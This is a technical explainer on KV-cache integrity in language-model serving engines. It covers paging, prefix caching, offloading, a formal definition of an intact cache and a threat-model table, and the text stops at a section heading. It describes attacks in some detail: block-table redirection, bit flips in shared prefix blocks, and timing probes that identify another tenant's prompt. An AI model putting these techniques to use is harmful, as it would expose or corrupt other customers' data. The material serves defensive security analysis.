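# Cache integrity in language model serving: defining it, stating a threat model and testing it

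## How a serving engine stores and shares a model's working memory

A large language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece, with each piece depending on everything before it. Companies that offer a model to many customers run it inside a serving engine, software such as vLLM or SGLang that groups incoming requests and runs the model on them together on graphics processors (GPUs). While the engine works on a request, it keeps intermediate results in memory so that the model does not have to recompute them for every new piece of text. Most of that memory goes to the key-value cache, or KV cache. Cache integrity means that each request reads exactly the cached state that the declared computation would give for its own input. When it fails, a customer can receive an answer computed from damaged numbers or from someone else's text.

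The cache takes up a good part of the GPU's memory. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced vLLM, describes a model with 13 billion parameters on a GPU with 40 GB of memory. The model's weights fill about 65% of that memory, and the cache, which holds the state of the running requests, fills close to 30%. The weights stay fixed while the engine runs, but the cache grows with every token and shrinks whenever a request ends.

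### Tokens and attention

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens and replaces each one with an integer from a fixed vocabulary. *Cache Me, Catch You* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on serving caches, notes that each model has its own tokenizer and that developers generally do not treat it as secret. Anyone who knows which model a service runs can therefore work out which tokens a given text will become.

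Inside the model, a vector (a list of numbers) represents each token, and a stack of layers updates these vectors one layer after another. Tokens exchange information in one part of each layer, called attention. The modern form comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. A layer runs several attention computations side by side, and each of these is a head. For one head, let $x_i$ be the vector of the token at position $i$. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

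$$q_i = W_q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_k x_i, \qquad v_i = W_v x_i$$

It then takes the dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key of every position up to and including $i$, and divides by the square root of $d$, the length of the key vectors. This gives a score $s_{ij}$ for each position $j$. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head's output is the sum of the values under those weights:

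$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{t \le i} e^{s_{it}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,v_j$$

Suppose two positions have scores 2 and 0. The exponentials are about 7.39 and 1, so the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is 0.88 times the first value plus 0.12 times the second. The keys therefore affect how much each value contributes to the output. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from getting too large as $d$ grows. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products would push the softmax into a region where training makes hardly any progress.

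The sums run only up to $i$, so later text never changes the key or value of an earlier token. An engine can compute these two vectors once, store them and reuse them until the request ends. Each query is used only at its own position, so a KV cache holds only keys and values.

A stored key or value does, however, depend on the tokens before its own. From the second layer on, $x_i$ carries information from earlier positions, so the token "bank" has different cached vectors in "the river bank" and in "the central bank". An engine therefore cannot keep one entry per word and use it everywhere.

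### One request from prompt to answer

Take a customer who sends a prompt of 40 tokens and gets an answer of 100. The engine handles this in two phases.

In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once. All 40 tokens are already known, so the GPU can compute their queries, keys and values in parallel, layer by layer. The engine stores the keys and values. The model then outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the engine uses these probabilities to pick the first token of the answer.

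Decode produces the rest of the answer one token at a time. The engine feeds the newest token into the model. In each layer, the model computes a query, key and value for that token, the engine adds the key and value to the cache, and attention reads the stored keys and values of all positions so far. The model then outputs the next token. This repeats until the model emits an end-of-text marker or the answer reaches a length limit. Prefill has already supplied the first token, so an answer of 100 tokens takes 99 decode steps. In a model whose attention covers the full text, each step reads the prompt's keys and values again.

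*LLMs in Cloud*, a survey of serving systems (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026), describes prefill as limited by computing power and decode as limited by memory bandwidth. Decode needs that bandwidth because generating each token requires loading all the weights and reading the stored history. Engines reduce the load by batching, which means running each decode step for many requests together so that the weights are loaded once for all of them. After each step, they remove finished requests and admit new ones. The caches of different tenants (customers or user groups that share an engine) therefore sit in the same GPU memory at the same time.

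### How much memory a token takes

Qwen3-8B is an open-weight model with about 8 billion parameters that security researchers have used for cache experiments. The configuration file that Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, publishes for it lists 36 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and the number format bfloat16, which takes 2 bytes per number. Each token needs one key and one value for every layer and every key-value head:

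$$2 \times 36 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 147{,}456 \text{ bytes} = 144 \text{ KiB}$$

Sixteen tokens take 2.25 MiB, which holds roughly 1.2 million numbers. A request that uses all 40,960 positions in the configuration would take about 5.6 GiB.

Qwen3-8B uses fairly little cache memory because its 32 query heads share 8 key-value heads. Four query heads use each set of keys and values, so the cache is a quarter of the size it would be without sharing. Kwon and colleagues calculated that OPT-13B, an older model without such sharing, needs 800 KB of cache per token.

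### KV blocks and the block table

Nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be, so older engines reserved one continuous block of memory per request, large enough for the longest answer allowed. Kwon and colleagues found that between 20.4% and 38.2% of the reserved cache memory in such systems held token data.

Their remedy, PagedAttention, borrows from how operating systems manage memory. The engine divides the cache into KV blocks of fixed size and allocates them one at a time as a request grows. By default, a vLLM block holds 16 tokens, according to Ozeri and Harnik's *Inside vLLM’s New KV Offloading Connector*. A request's blocks can lie anywhere in memory, so the engine records their locations and order in a block table, which has one row per request.

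In a made-up example, two requests of 32 tokens each are running. Counting starts at 0.

| | Entry 0 (positions 0–15) | Entry 1 (positions 16–31) |
|---|---|---|
| Request A | physical block 7 | physical block 1 |
| Request B | physical block 2 | physical block 5 |

To find the key and value of position $p$, the engine divides $p$ by the block size. The whole part of the result gives the entry in the row, and the remainder gives the slot inside the block. *BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, 2026), a paper on attacks against this lookup, writes the two parts as $\lfloor p/16 \rfloor$ and $p \bmod 16$ for blocks of 16 tokens. Position 20 gives entry 1 and slot 4, which is in physical block 1 for request A and physical block 5 for request B. When A produces another token, at position 32, both of its blocks are full, so the engine takes a free block, say number 3, and A's row becomes 7, 1,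 3.

In vLLM a row is an array of 32-bit integers, and the engine uses the same entry to read a block and to write to it. The blocks contain keys and values but no customer's name. If A's second entry were 5 instead of 1, attention would read B's text as the second half of A's, and the computation would finish without an error. SGLang uses a table that maps each request to its token slots for the same purpose.

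### Prefix caching

The engine may also deliberately point several rows to the same physical block. Many requests to a service begin with identical text, typically a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). Identical beginnings give identical keys and values, so the engine can compute them for the first request and let later ones read the same blocks. This technique, called prefix caching, is on by default in vLLM and SGLang, and Wu and colleagues report the same for the commercial interfaces of OpenAI and Google's Gemini.

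The engine needs a quick way to tell whether it already holds a suitable block. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, a page of the project's documentation, sets out the method. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short fingerprint, and vLLM computes one for each full block $j$:

$$h_j = H(h_{j-1},\ \text{tokens in block } j,\ \text{extra keys})$$

The extra keys cover anything else that affects the result, such as the fingerprint of an image in the prompt. They can also include a salt, a string that restricts reuse to requests with the same salt. Each hash is computed partly from the previous one, so $h_j$ identifies the whole text up to the end of block $j$. Correct reuse requires this because a block's keys and values depend on all earlier tokens. The scheme also assumes that two different texts never share a hash. Since version 0.11, vLLM has used the cryptographic function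 SHA-256 by default to make such collisions improbable.

When a request arrives, the scheduler (the part of the engine that decides what runs next) hashes the prompt's blocks in order from the front and looks each hash up. It stops at the first miss, and the engine computes the rest of the prompt. The engine reuses only full blocks. In the documentation's example, a block holds 4 tokens, and a new prompt of 14 tokens shares its first 10 with an earlier request. The engine reuses the first two blocks, or 8 tokens, and recomputes the third because only 2 of its 4 tokens match.

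The engine must not reassign a shared block while a request is still reading it, so each block carries a reference count, the number of requests now using it. A cache hit raises the count by one, and the end of a request lowers it by one. When the count reaches zero, the block joins the tail of a queue of free blocks but keeps its contents and its hash, so a later request can still find it and take it back out. The engine evicts a block only when it needs space. It takes the block at the head of the queue, which has been unused for longest, deletes its hash and gives the block to a new request.

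In the same example, ten blocks exist, two requests have finished, and the free queue is 7, 8, 9, 4, 3, 2, 6, 5, 1, 0. A third request arrives with 29 tokens, which need eight blocks. Its first 12 tokens match the first request, so the engine pulls the matching blocks 0, 1 and 2 out of the queue and takes the other five from the head: 7, 8, 9, 4 and 3. Block 3 still held reusable data from the first request, and that data is now lost. The engine queues a finished request's blocks in reverse order, last block first, because other requests are most likely to share the opening of a text. Blocks 0 and 1 were therefore at the tail of the queue, which the engine takes from last.

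A popular prefix can therefore stay in memory for a very long time. As long as one running request uses a block, its count is above zero and the block is not in the queue at all. If traffic pauses, the block goes to the tail, and on a busy service the next request with that system prompt is likely to reclaim it long before it reaches the head. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, conclude that popular prefix blocks can remain cached indefinitely. In their experiments every request opened with the same system prompt of about 103 tokens. That prompt fills six blocks completely and puts 7 tokens into a seventh, whose other slots hold text from the individual request, so only the first six were reliably shared. For Qwen3-8B those six blocks come to 13.5 MiB, in a single copy that every request reads. (Second copies do occur.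 If a request recomputes a block that already exists, vLLM keeps both until that request ends.)

vLLM's developers call prefix caching "almost a free lunch" that leaves the model's outputs unchanged. This is true on the condition that the lookup finds the right block and that the block still holds what the model first wrote there. Once a block is full, the engine never writes to it while it remains cached. Yamamoto and Matsuura point out that this is a convention of the software, and that neither the hardware nor the operating system enforces it.

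### Semantic caches

Some services put a second kind of cache, called a semantic cache, in front of the model. It stores finished answers with the questions that led to them, and returns an old answer when a new question is similar enough. *A Three-Layer Caching Architecture for Low-Latency LLM Web Search* (2026) describes a typical one. The system turns each question into an embedding, a vector of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the stored embeddings. If the best similarity is at least 0.90, the user gets the stored answer and the language model does not run. "Weather India" and "India weather forecast" score about 0.94, so the second question receives the first one's answer. This system keeps entries for five minutes and separates them by session.

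The two caches match requests differently. *Beyond Query Similarity* (2026) explains that reusing model state depends on shared token sequences, while reusing answers requires judging that a response to one request is still valid for another. A semantic cache can therefore return a wrong answer even when it works as designed.

### Moving the cache between machines

Since prefill needs computing power and decode needs memory bandwidth, many operators now run them on separate machines. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) calls this the dominant arrangement for large-scale serving, although vLLM still labels its version experimental in the title of *Disaggregated Prefilling (experimental)*. One instance of the engine processes the prompt, and a component called a connector transfers the resulting cache to another instance, which writes the answer. A prompt of 10,000 tokens on Qwen3-8B produces about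 1.4 GiB of cache to transfer. According to *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026), the Mooncake system streams the cache layer by layer during prefill, whereas vLLM's NIXL connector fetches it afterwards, which adds the whole transfer time to the user's wait for the first token.

Cloudflare, a network company that hosts the large open model Kimi K2.5, uses Mooncake's software to spread the cache over several GPUs and extend it onto solid-state drives. A further caching layer lets every machine in a cluster reuse what another has computed. Cloudflare also got its heaviest internal users to label their requests by session, so that each request goes to where the session's earlier cache is stored. The share of input tokens served from cache at peak times rose from 60% to 80%.

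### Offloading the cache to other storage

GPU memory fills up even with careful management. When the first version of vLLM had to interrupt a request, it could either copy the request's blocks to the computer's main memory and bring them back later, or discard them and compute them again. In tests by Ozeri and Harnik with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, loading a prompt's cache from main memory cut the wait for the first token by a factor of 2 to 22 compared with computing the cache, depending on the length of the prompt.

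*Tiered KV Cache Offloading in vLLM* (Ozeri, Harnik and colleagues, 2026) describes how newer versions go further. Everything leaving the GPU first passes into main memory. From there the engine can copy it to files, to object storage (the kind cloud providers rent out) or to other machines. Storage is slower than main memory, but in the paper's benchmark with more than 128 simultaneous conversations, using it more than doubled throughput over the alternatives.

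The file store derives each file's name from the token sequence, so identical text leads to the same file, and engines with access to the same storage share their caches without further configuration. The format in main memory is also the same whatever GPU or attention software produced the data. A block computed on one machine may therefore remain on a shared disk after it is removed from that machine's GPU, and another machine may later use it to process a different customer's request.

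### What a threat model is

Whether any of this is a security problem depends on who might interfere and what they can do. A threat model is a written statement of those assumptions. It lists the possible attackers, their access and knowledge, the parts of the system they can reach, the harm they intend and what the analysis leaves out. Yamamoto and Matsuura, for example, assume an attacker who is an ordinary tenant on the same GPU and can cause bit flips (changes to single stored bits) in its memory, targeting the values in shared prefix blocks. They state that nobody has yet shown a physical attack reaching a chosen block, and that their experiments assume one can.

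Security work sorts harms under three properties:

- **Confidentiality:** information reaches only those who are entitled to it.
- **Integrity:** data and results are what they ought to be, with no unauthorised or accidental change.
- **Availability:** the service responds when its legitimate users need it.

A fault can breach different properties depending on which request it affects. In Wang and colleagues' threat model, the attacker changes one entry in the block table. If the entry belongs to the attacker's own request, the model reads the victim's text and may reveal it in the reply, which breaches confidentiality. If it belongs to the victim's request, the attacker's text influences the victim's answer, which breaches integrity.

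## What it means for a cache to be intact

Anyone who wants to test a KV cache for integrity first has to state what the cache ought to contain, and most security papers leave that unstated. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?*, call the cache a "robustness boundary", because damage can enter there even when the prompt and the model's weights are secure. They write the damage at position $j$ as something added to the stored key:

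$$\tilde{k}_j = k_j + \delta_j$$

On this view, the cache is intact when every $\delta_j$ is zero. Researchers can check this in an experiment because they have the clean key and make the change themselves, but in a running service nobody has a clean copy to subtract.

Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan (2025), in *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, use the phrase "cache integrity analysis" for a different kind of experiment. They let a model write about espresso, then overwrote part of its cache with state that the same model had computed for a text about the life of a star. The inserted numbers were wrong only for this conversation, so someone who inspected them alone would have no reason to reject them. A definition of an intact cache therefore has to refer to the text of the request that reads the cache.

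### Four rules for finding the right entry

Wu and colleagues come closest to a formal standard. They describe every kind of serving cache with two formulas:

$$k = H(S(d,m),\ id), \qquad v = F(R(k,\mathcal{K}),\ \mathcal{V})$$

The input $d$ is a text or an image, and $m$ is its metadata, such as the width of the image. The function $S$ turns both into a string of bytes. $H$ computes a key from those bytes and $id$, an optional name for the tenant's part of the cache. This key labels a cache entry and is unrelated to the key vectors of attention. $R$ then searches the stored keys $\mathcal{K}$ for a match, and $F$ fetches the value from the store $\mathcal{V}$. Wu and colleagues derive four rules from the two formulas. In these rules, $\simeq$ means "equivalent" and "negl" stands for a negligibly small probability.

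| Rule | Formula | How a cache breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound serialisation | $S(d_1,m_1)=S(d_2,m_2) \Rightarrow d_1 \simeq d_2$ | vLLM identified an image by its pixel bytes alone, so two images of different dimensions could share a key |
| Separate namespaces | $id_1 \ne id_2 \Rightarrow k_1 \ne k_2$ | The key leaves out the tenant, so tenants reach one another's entries |
| Collision-resistant hashing | $x_1 \ne x_2:\ \Pr[H(x_1)=H(x_2)] \le \text{negl}$ | An engine uses a fast hash function that does not resist deliberate collisions |
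| Safe retrieval | $k \in \mathcal{K} \wedge k_{\text{query}} \simeq k$, with the other rules satisfied | A semantic cache treats two different questions as one |

All four rules constrain the path from an input to an entry. The value $v$ is whatever the store returns. An engine could therefore obey every rule and find the right entry, but then read a block whose contents had since changed, or follow a block table that pointed to a different block.

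The rules do not quite fit correctness within lookup either. Sound serialisation compares only inputs, so it allows two versions of a model to share a cache entry for the same prompt, although they compute different keys and values. Separate namespaces require more than correctness does. Two tenants who send the same prompt to the same model need exactly the same state, so sharing one copy does not change the answer either of them gets.

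Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, separate the two concerns. They write $KV(x,c)$ for the state that a worker (one running instance of the engine) computes for tokens $x$ under configuration $c$, and require two things of the function that makes the keys:

$$KV(x,c_1) \ne KV(x,c_2) \Rightarrow \text{Key}(x,c_1) \ne \text{Key}(x,c_2)$$

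$$\neg\,\text{ShareAllowed}(c_1,c_2) \Rightarrow \text{Key}(x,c_1) \ne \text{Key}(x,c_2)$$

Cache integrity covers only the first line, which keeps a request from receiving state that is wrong for it. The second line keeps tenants apart when the operator has promised to do so, even where sharing would not make the answer wrong.

### The declared computation

None of these papers covers the whole path from the lookup to the numbers that attention reads. The definition below is a synthesis and appears in none of them. It takes from Song and colleagues the idea that state is right or wrong relative to a declared configuration. Its treatment of memory draws most on *KVGuard* (Cheong, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which looks for bugs in vLLM and SGLang by recording which requests hold each block and which of the block's slots a request has filled.

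A declared computation $D$ fixes four things:

- the weights, including any adapter (a small set of extra weights that fits a model to one task or customer);
- the precision, meaning the number formats of the weights, the arithmetic and the stored cache;
- the reuse policy, which determines when the engine may take state computed earlier and in what context that state must have been computed;
- the request's own tokens, including the system prompt and anything else that the service adds.

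A survey of cache management, *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), also lists tokenisation, position encoding and attention layout among the things that determine whether stored state is valid. A full declaration has to specify these.

An adapter's name does not reliably identify its weights. The SGLang release that Song and colleagues tested identifies adapters by name and file path. When they replaced an adapter's weights but kept the path, the cache key stayed the same, and the new worker received the old adapter's state for a prefix of 5,376 tokens. A hash of the weights would have detected the change.

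Now let $x_r$ be the tokens of request $r$, and let $C_D(x_r,p)$ be the keys and values that $D$ gives for position $p$ in all layers and heads. Let $R_t(r,p)$ be what attention actually reads for that position at step $t$. The cache has integrity for $r$ if

$$R_t(r,p) = C_D(x_r,p)$$

for every position and every step that reads it.

### Four conditions

This equation can fail at four points between the search for an entry and the read. As before, $i = \lfloor p/16 \rfloor$ is the block-table entry for position $p$, and $s = p \bmod 16$ is the slot inside the block.

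Lookup comes first. Suppose the engine finds a stored entry that some worker computed for text $x_e$ under computation $D_e$. It may reuse the entry only if

$$C_{D_e}(x_e,p) = C_D(x_r,p) \quad \text{for every position } p \text{ in the block}$$

A cache can fail to be intact with only two adapters and one prompt. Song and colleagues trained two adapters to give opposite labels to short reviews and let them share a cache whose keys didn't identify the adapter. When the second adapter received state computed under the first, its accuracy over 100 reviews fell from 94% to 64%. Thirty-two answers changed from right to wrong, and two changed from wrong to right. There was no attacker, and the engine reported no error.

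Once the engine has chosen a physical block, through a lookup or by taking a free one, the block table has to point to it. Let $A_r[i]$ be the chosen block and $T_r[i]$ the entry in the table. The mapping condition is

$$T_r[i] = A_r[i]$$

This condition must hold in every copy of the table, because engines build the table in main memory and copy the relevant rows to the GPU before each step. Cheong and colleagues list bugs in which the GPU's copy was out of date. In the earlier example of requests A and B, the smallest violation is a 5 instead of a 1 in A's second entry. Wang and colleagues study this kind of redirection as an attack.

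The content condition concerns the stored numbers. If $M_t[b,s]$ is what slot $s$ of block $b$ holds at time $t$, and $w$ is the time of the last permitted write to that slot, then until the engine gives the block to new data

$$M_t[b,s] = M_w[b,s]$$

A flipped sign bit that changes one value from 0.5 to −0.5 violates the condition, and so does a write that the engine should not have made. In a vLLM bug that Cheong and colleagues describe, two requests shared a block for the words "It is". The engine should have stored the second request's next word, "job", in a separate block, but the scheduler had moved that request's writing position back by two places, so the engine wrote "job" over "is" in the shared block. Every later request that reused the prefix would read the wrong word, even though the block table was correct throughout.

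The lifetime condition is needed because engines recycle blocks. Give each block a generation number $g_t(b)$, which increases whenever the engine assigns the block to new data, and let $g^*$ be the generation in which a worker stored the data that $r$ expects. Every read must satisfy

$$g_t(b) = g^* \quad \text{and slot } s \text{ has been filled in generation } g^*$$

Cheong and colleagues found a violation of the first half in SGLang. When a request ended, the engine released its block for "It is", but the prefix cache still listed that block. The next request stored "I see" there. A third request beginning "It is" then followed the cache entry to the block and read "I see". The hash and the table were correct, and the numbers in the block had not changed since they were last written. The second half fails when a block is never filled. In another vLLM bug, the engine should have loaded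 two blocks from main memory but loaded only one and marked both as ready. Attention then read whatever the other block had held before.

Cheong and colleagues track two fields per block, which correspond closely to mapping and lifetime. Their permission field lists requests by an identifier that the engine never reuses, so it also acts as a generation number. Neither field would reveal a flipped bit, because a bit flip doesn't change the block's ownership.

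If all four conditions hold, the equation follows. Mapping takes the read to the chosen block, lifetime ensures that the block still holds the expected data, content ensures that the numbers are as the worker wrote them, and lookup ensures that they suit this request. The lookup condition doesn't apply to a block that the request filled itself. The argument assumes that the worker carried out $D$ correctly when it filled the block. This assumption fails if the worker has a faulty arithmetic unit or had just read a damaged block. Damage in one block also passes into the later blocks that the engine computes from it. A checksum taken when the engine stores those later blocks won't detect the error, because their contents were already wrong. Checksums can therefore test the content condition, but only a comparison with a clean recomputation tests the whole equation.

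### Noninterference

Computer security has an older property that sounds much like this one. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced noninterference in 1982, and SRI, the research institute where the theory was developed, explains it in terms of two security domains. One does not interfere with the other if nothing it does can influence the outputs that the other sees afterwards. For a serving engine the domains are tenants. Let $w$ be the sequence of everything that all tenants do, and let $\text{purge}_v(w)$ be the same sequence without the actions of tenant $v$. Tenant $v$ does not interfere with tenant $u$ if

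$$\text{out}_u(w) = \text{out}_u(\text{purge}_v(w))$$

One can test whether the formula holds by sending a fixed set of requests as tenant $u$, once alone and once with $v$ active, and comparing the answers. *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (2023) applies the same idea to stored data, requiring that two datasets give a group of users the same output if they agree on everything that group may see. Neither test requires access to the cache or knowledge of the correct numbers, which makes noninterference attractive to an outside auditor.

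Cache integrity is different from noninterference. A stray bit flip on a machine with one tenant corrupts the cache without any interference between tenants, and so does a wrong adapter that the engine picks up from a tenant's own earlier request. Noninterference can also fail while the cache is intact. If response times count as outputs, ordinary prefix caching violates noninterference, because one tenant's request makes another's faster. The two properties do support each other. $C_D(x_r,p)$ depends on the declaration and on the request's own tokens, so an intact cache cannot carry one tenant's text into another's answer, although other parts of the engine still can.

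### Hard cases

Rounding complicates any definition that contains the word "exactly". Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the result. In bfloat16, which keeps eight significant binary digits, $(256+1)+1$ gives 256, because 257 rounds to 256 both times, while $256+(1+1)$ gives 258. GPUs usually add in a wider format, which makes the discrepancy much smaller but does not remove it. An engine may add in one order for a batch of three requests and in another for a batch of thirty, so the same prompt can get slightly different keys.

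It would be silly to call every such difference a violation. The declaration can instead allow a set of results, $\mathcal{C}_D(x_r,p)$, one for each permitted order of operations, and the equation becomes

$$R_t(r,p) \in \mathcal{C}_D(x_r,p)$$

A tester would estimate the size of this set from the noise floor, the spread between runs in which nothing has gone wrong. A comparison with recomputed state will not detect corruption smaller than that spread. The content condition avoids this weakness because it requires the stored bits to stay as they are, whatever the rounding produced, so a tester can compare them one by one.

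A declaration cannot excuse an operation that makes one request's cache depend on other requests, because $C_D$ takes only one request's tokens as its argument. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, checked 1,680 model files for noninterference between users in the same batch. They proved 361 safe for the input sizes they examined and found leakage in 269. The cause was an operation that converts numbers to 8 bits and sets its scale by the smallest and largest values in the whole batch, including those from other users. They think this leak may be hard to exploit. But if a language model worked this way, the keys for a prompt would depend on the other requests in the batch, and the request's own tokens would not determine a single correct state.

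An operator may also store the cache in 8 bits by choice. Cloudflare does this for the decode phase of the model Kimi K2.6, as Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* explains. The 8-bit format FP8 takes half the space of the usual 16-bit format BF16 (another name for bfloat16), so memory holds about 1.37 million tokens of context instead of 686,000. The company compared the two formats on its test suite, with scores in per cent unless marked otherwise:

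| Test | BF16 cache | FP8 cache |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.24 | 94.09 |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 89.06 | 89.14 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 66.72 | 67.49 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.11 | 89.04 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 80.29 | 79.29 |
| Internal benchmark | 61 of 63 | 61 of 63 |
| Valid tool calls | 92.2 | 92.6 |

Both caches are intact because each matches its own declaration, even though most stored numbers differ between the two columns. Whether they are intact doesn't depend on their scores. Cloudflare calls the results indistinguishable but gives no margins of error, and the largest loss is one point on MMLU-Pro. Answers can also differ when scores are equal. When Song and colleagues let a worker reuse state from a copy of the model with weights in another precision, 34 of 40 outputs changed, but they measured no significant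 loss of accuracy. That reuse was undeclared and violated the lookup condition, but a benchmark would not have detected the violation.

A mismatch in the format of the cache itself is much worse, although a change of format is harmless when every reader applies it. In SGLang, Song and colleagues had one worker read state that another had written in a different number type. Accuracy on a two-way sentiment task fell from at least 0.945 to about 0.47, which is no better than guessing, and accuracy on a reasoning task fell to zero.

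Reuse of text from another context is harder to judge. Some systems store the state of a passage, such as a page from a manual, and insert it into later prompts regardless of what comes before it. Since keys and values depend on the preceding text, the result differs from what the model would compute for the full prompt. If the operator has declared ordinary prefix caching, this breaks the lookup condition. The operator can declare this form of reuse instead, but the declaration must specify the context in which the engine computes the passage, for instance with no text before it. If the engine keeps the version from whichever request came first, the correct state depends on another user's prompt, which is the same defect as a scale set by the whole batch. An attacker can also exploit this kind of reuse through ordinary requests.

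A semantic cache does not fit the equation, because the model never reads any keys or values for the new question. One can still check whether the stored answer is unaltered and in date, and whether the similarity passed the threshold. But "Is the clinic open on Saturday?" and "Is the clinic open on Sunday?" may well be similar enough to pass it. The rule of safe retrieval permits similarity matching only if matched inputs are equivalent, which a similarity threshold cannot guarantee. Semantic caches therefore need a separate requirement, that the old answer be valid for the new question, and testing this requires looking at answers.

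The last hard case is an operator who edits the cache on purpose. Ganesh and colleagues point to research on activation steering, in which developers add chosen vectors to a model's internal state to change how it behaves. An operator could do the same to cached values, or delete old entries to save memory. The edit might even be numerically identical to an attacker's and differ only in being declared, so it matters who can see the declaration. If the operator tells customers that they are using the plain model and edits the cache privately, the engine passes every internal test but fails a test against what customers were told. The people who rely on a declaration should be able to see it, and it should be specific enough for one of them to recompute the state. Otherwise an operator could declare that the right state is whatever the engine holds, and no cache would ever count as corrupt.

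### Prompt injection, weight tampering and timing leaks

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will process, such as a web page or an email. The hidden text becomes part of the request's tokens, so the cache holds exactly what the model should compute for them and meets all four conditions. With tampered weights, the cache correctly stores the output of the wrong model. That breaks the premise behind the four conditions, and the remedy is to verify the weights. Hossain and colleagues distinguish these two attacks from cache corruption by the attacker's access. Prompt injection works at the input, their examples of weight poisoning require access during training, and cache corruption happens while the model is running.

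An operator who sees only a bad answer can tell them apart by rerunning the request alone with all caches empty, including copies in main memory and on disk. If sampling is random, the operator also needs to fix the seed or compare token probabilities.

| Cause of the bad answer | Rerun on the same worker | Rerun on a worker with verified weights |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted KV cache | Recovers | Recovers |
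| Prompt injection | Stays bad | Stays bad |
| Tampered weights | Stays bad | Recovers |

Recovery on the same worker is strong evidence against the other two causes. It does not prove that the cache was at fault, since a transient arithmetic error would look the same.

Timing leaks break a cache's confidentiality but not its integrity, because every request still reads the right state. The answers are correct, so rerunning a request would not reveal the leak. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains that many engines compute cache keys from the tokens alone, so any tenant who sends the same prefix hits the same blocks. A hit is faster than a miss, so an attacker who measures the delay before the first token can learn whether someone else has recently sent a given text.

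How much an attacker can learn this way depends on what the attacker already suspects. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) notes that a hit requires a correct guess of all 16 tokens in a block. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{80}$ possibilities, far too many for blind guessing. Song and colleagues gave their attacker a list of candidate prompts. The victim used a salt, the string that restricts reuse in vLLM, but the shared store behind the engine left the salt out of its lookup keys. By timing each candidate, the attacker identified the victim's prompt every time from lists of up to ten and 93% of the time from a list of 100. The salt does not affect the computed keys and values, so reusing them across salts violates the permission to share, but the integrity equation still holds.

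### When a wrong read becomes a leak

Integrity and confidentiality are distinct, but a breach of integrity often leads to a breach of confidentiality because the model may quote text it should never have read. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) reports an incident in which cache pages became visible across requests. Other caches can fail in the same way. According to *Here is a GIFT* (2026), OpenAI took ChatGPT offline for a time in 2023 because a bug in a caching system had let some users see the titles and histories of other people's chats.

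Cached state can reveal users' text even though it consists of numbers. Luo and colleagues reconstructed users' inputs from unencrypted KV caches, and in one of their methods the model itself repeated the text that the cache represented. If a block reaches the wrong person, its text should count as disclosed, whether or not any of it appeared in a reply. The recipient may also have acted on an answer based partly on someone else's prompt, so an operator who reports the incident only as a data leak has told the recipient too little.

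## Who could tamper with the cache, and what access each needs

An operator can find the possible adversaries by following one KV block from GPU memory to every other place where the engine copies it. At each place, the operator asks who can read the block, change it or time accesses to it, and what that person must know to reach a particular customer's data. The operator asks the same questions about the records that describe the block, because a wrong record can send a request to the wrong data. *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models*, by Chen, Flansburg and Krasnov, describes how Cloudflare sends a request first to a prefill server and then to a decode server, together with information on how to transfer the cache. Anyone who could alter that information could misdirect the transfer, so the load balancer that routes the requests needs the same check, even if no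 key or value passes through it.

The table covers five cases, roughly in order of increasing access, and the last has no attacker. An API is the interface through which customers' programs send requests. A chat template is the fixed text and markers that a service puts around a user's message. The allocator state is the record of which blocks are free and the order in which the engine will allocate them.

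| Case | Can read | Can write | Can time | Must know | Conditions at risk | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests only | Own answers and error codes | Entries for own prompts, through the engine; can push out other entries | Delay of own requests | Model and tokenizer; usually the victim's system prompt or a passage the victim will use | Lookup; the others only through a bug | Any engine that tenants share through an API |
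| Code on the same machine | Own memory | Own memory; bit flips in nearby memory if the hardware is susceptible | Own memory accesses, which may reveal some of the engine's activity | For a chosen victim: tokenizer, chat template, block size, allocator state. For a random one: almost nothing | Content and mapping; in principle lookup and lifetime, whose records are also in memory | Rented or shared servers; services that run customers' code beside the engine |
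| Cache network or storage | Stored or transferred blocks, unless encrypted | The same blocks, and sometimes the transfer records | Transfers and lookups | Model, storage format, naming of entries; the tokens of a prefix to single it out | Lookup, content and lifetime; mapping through transfer records | Separate prefill and decode, offloading, shared cache stores |
| Insider or compromised engine | Everything | Everything, including the block table and any checks | Everything | Little in advance | All four | Every deployment |
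| No adversary | – | Wrong blocks or altered numbers, by accident | – | Nothing | All four | Every deployment, most visibly at high volume |

### Requests and neighbouring programs

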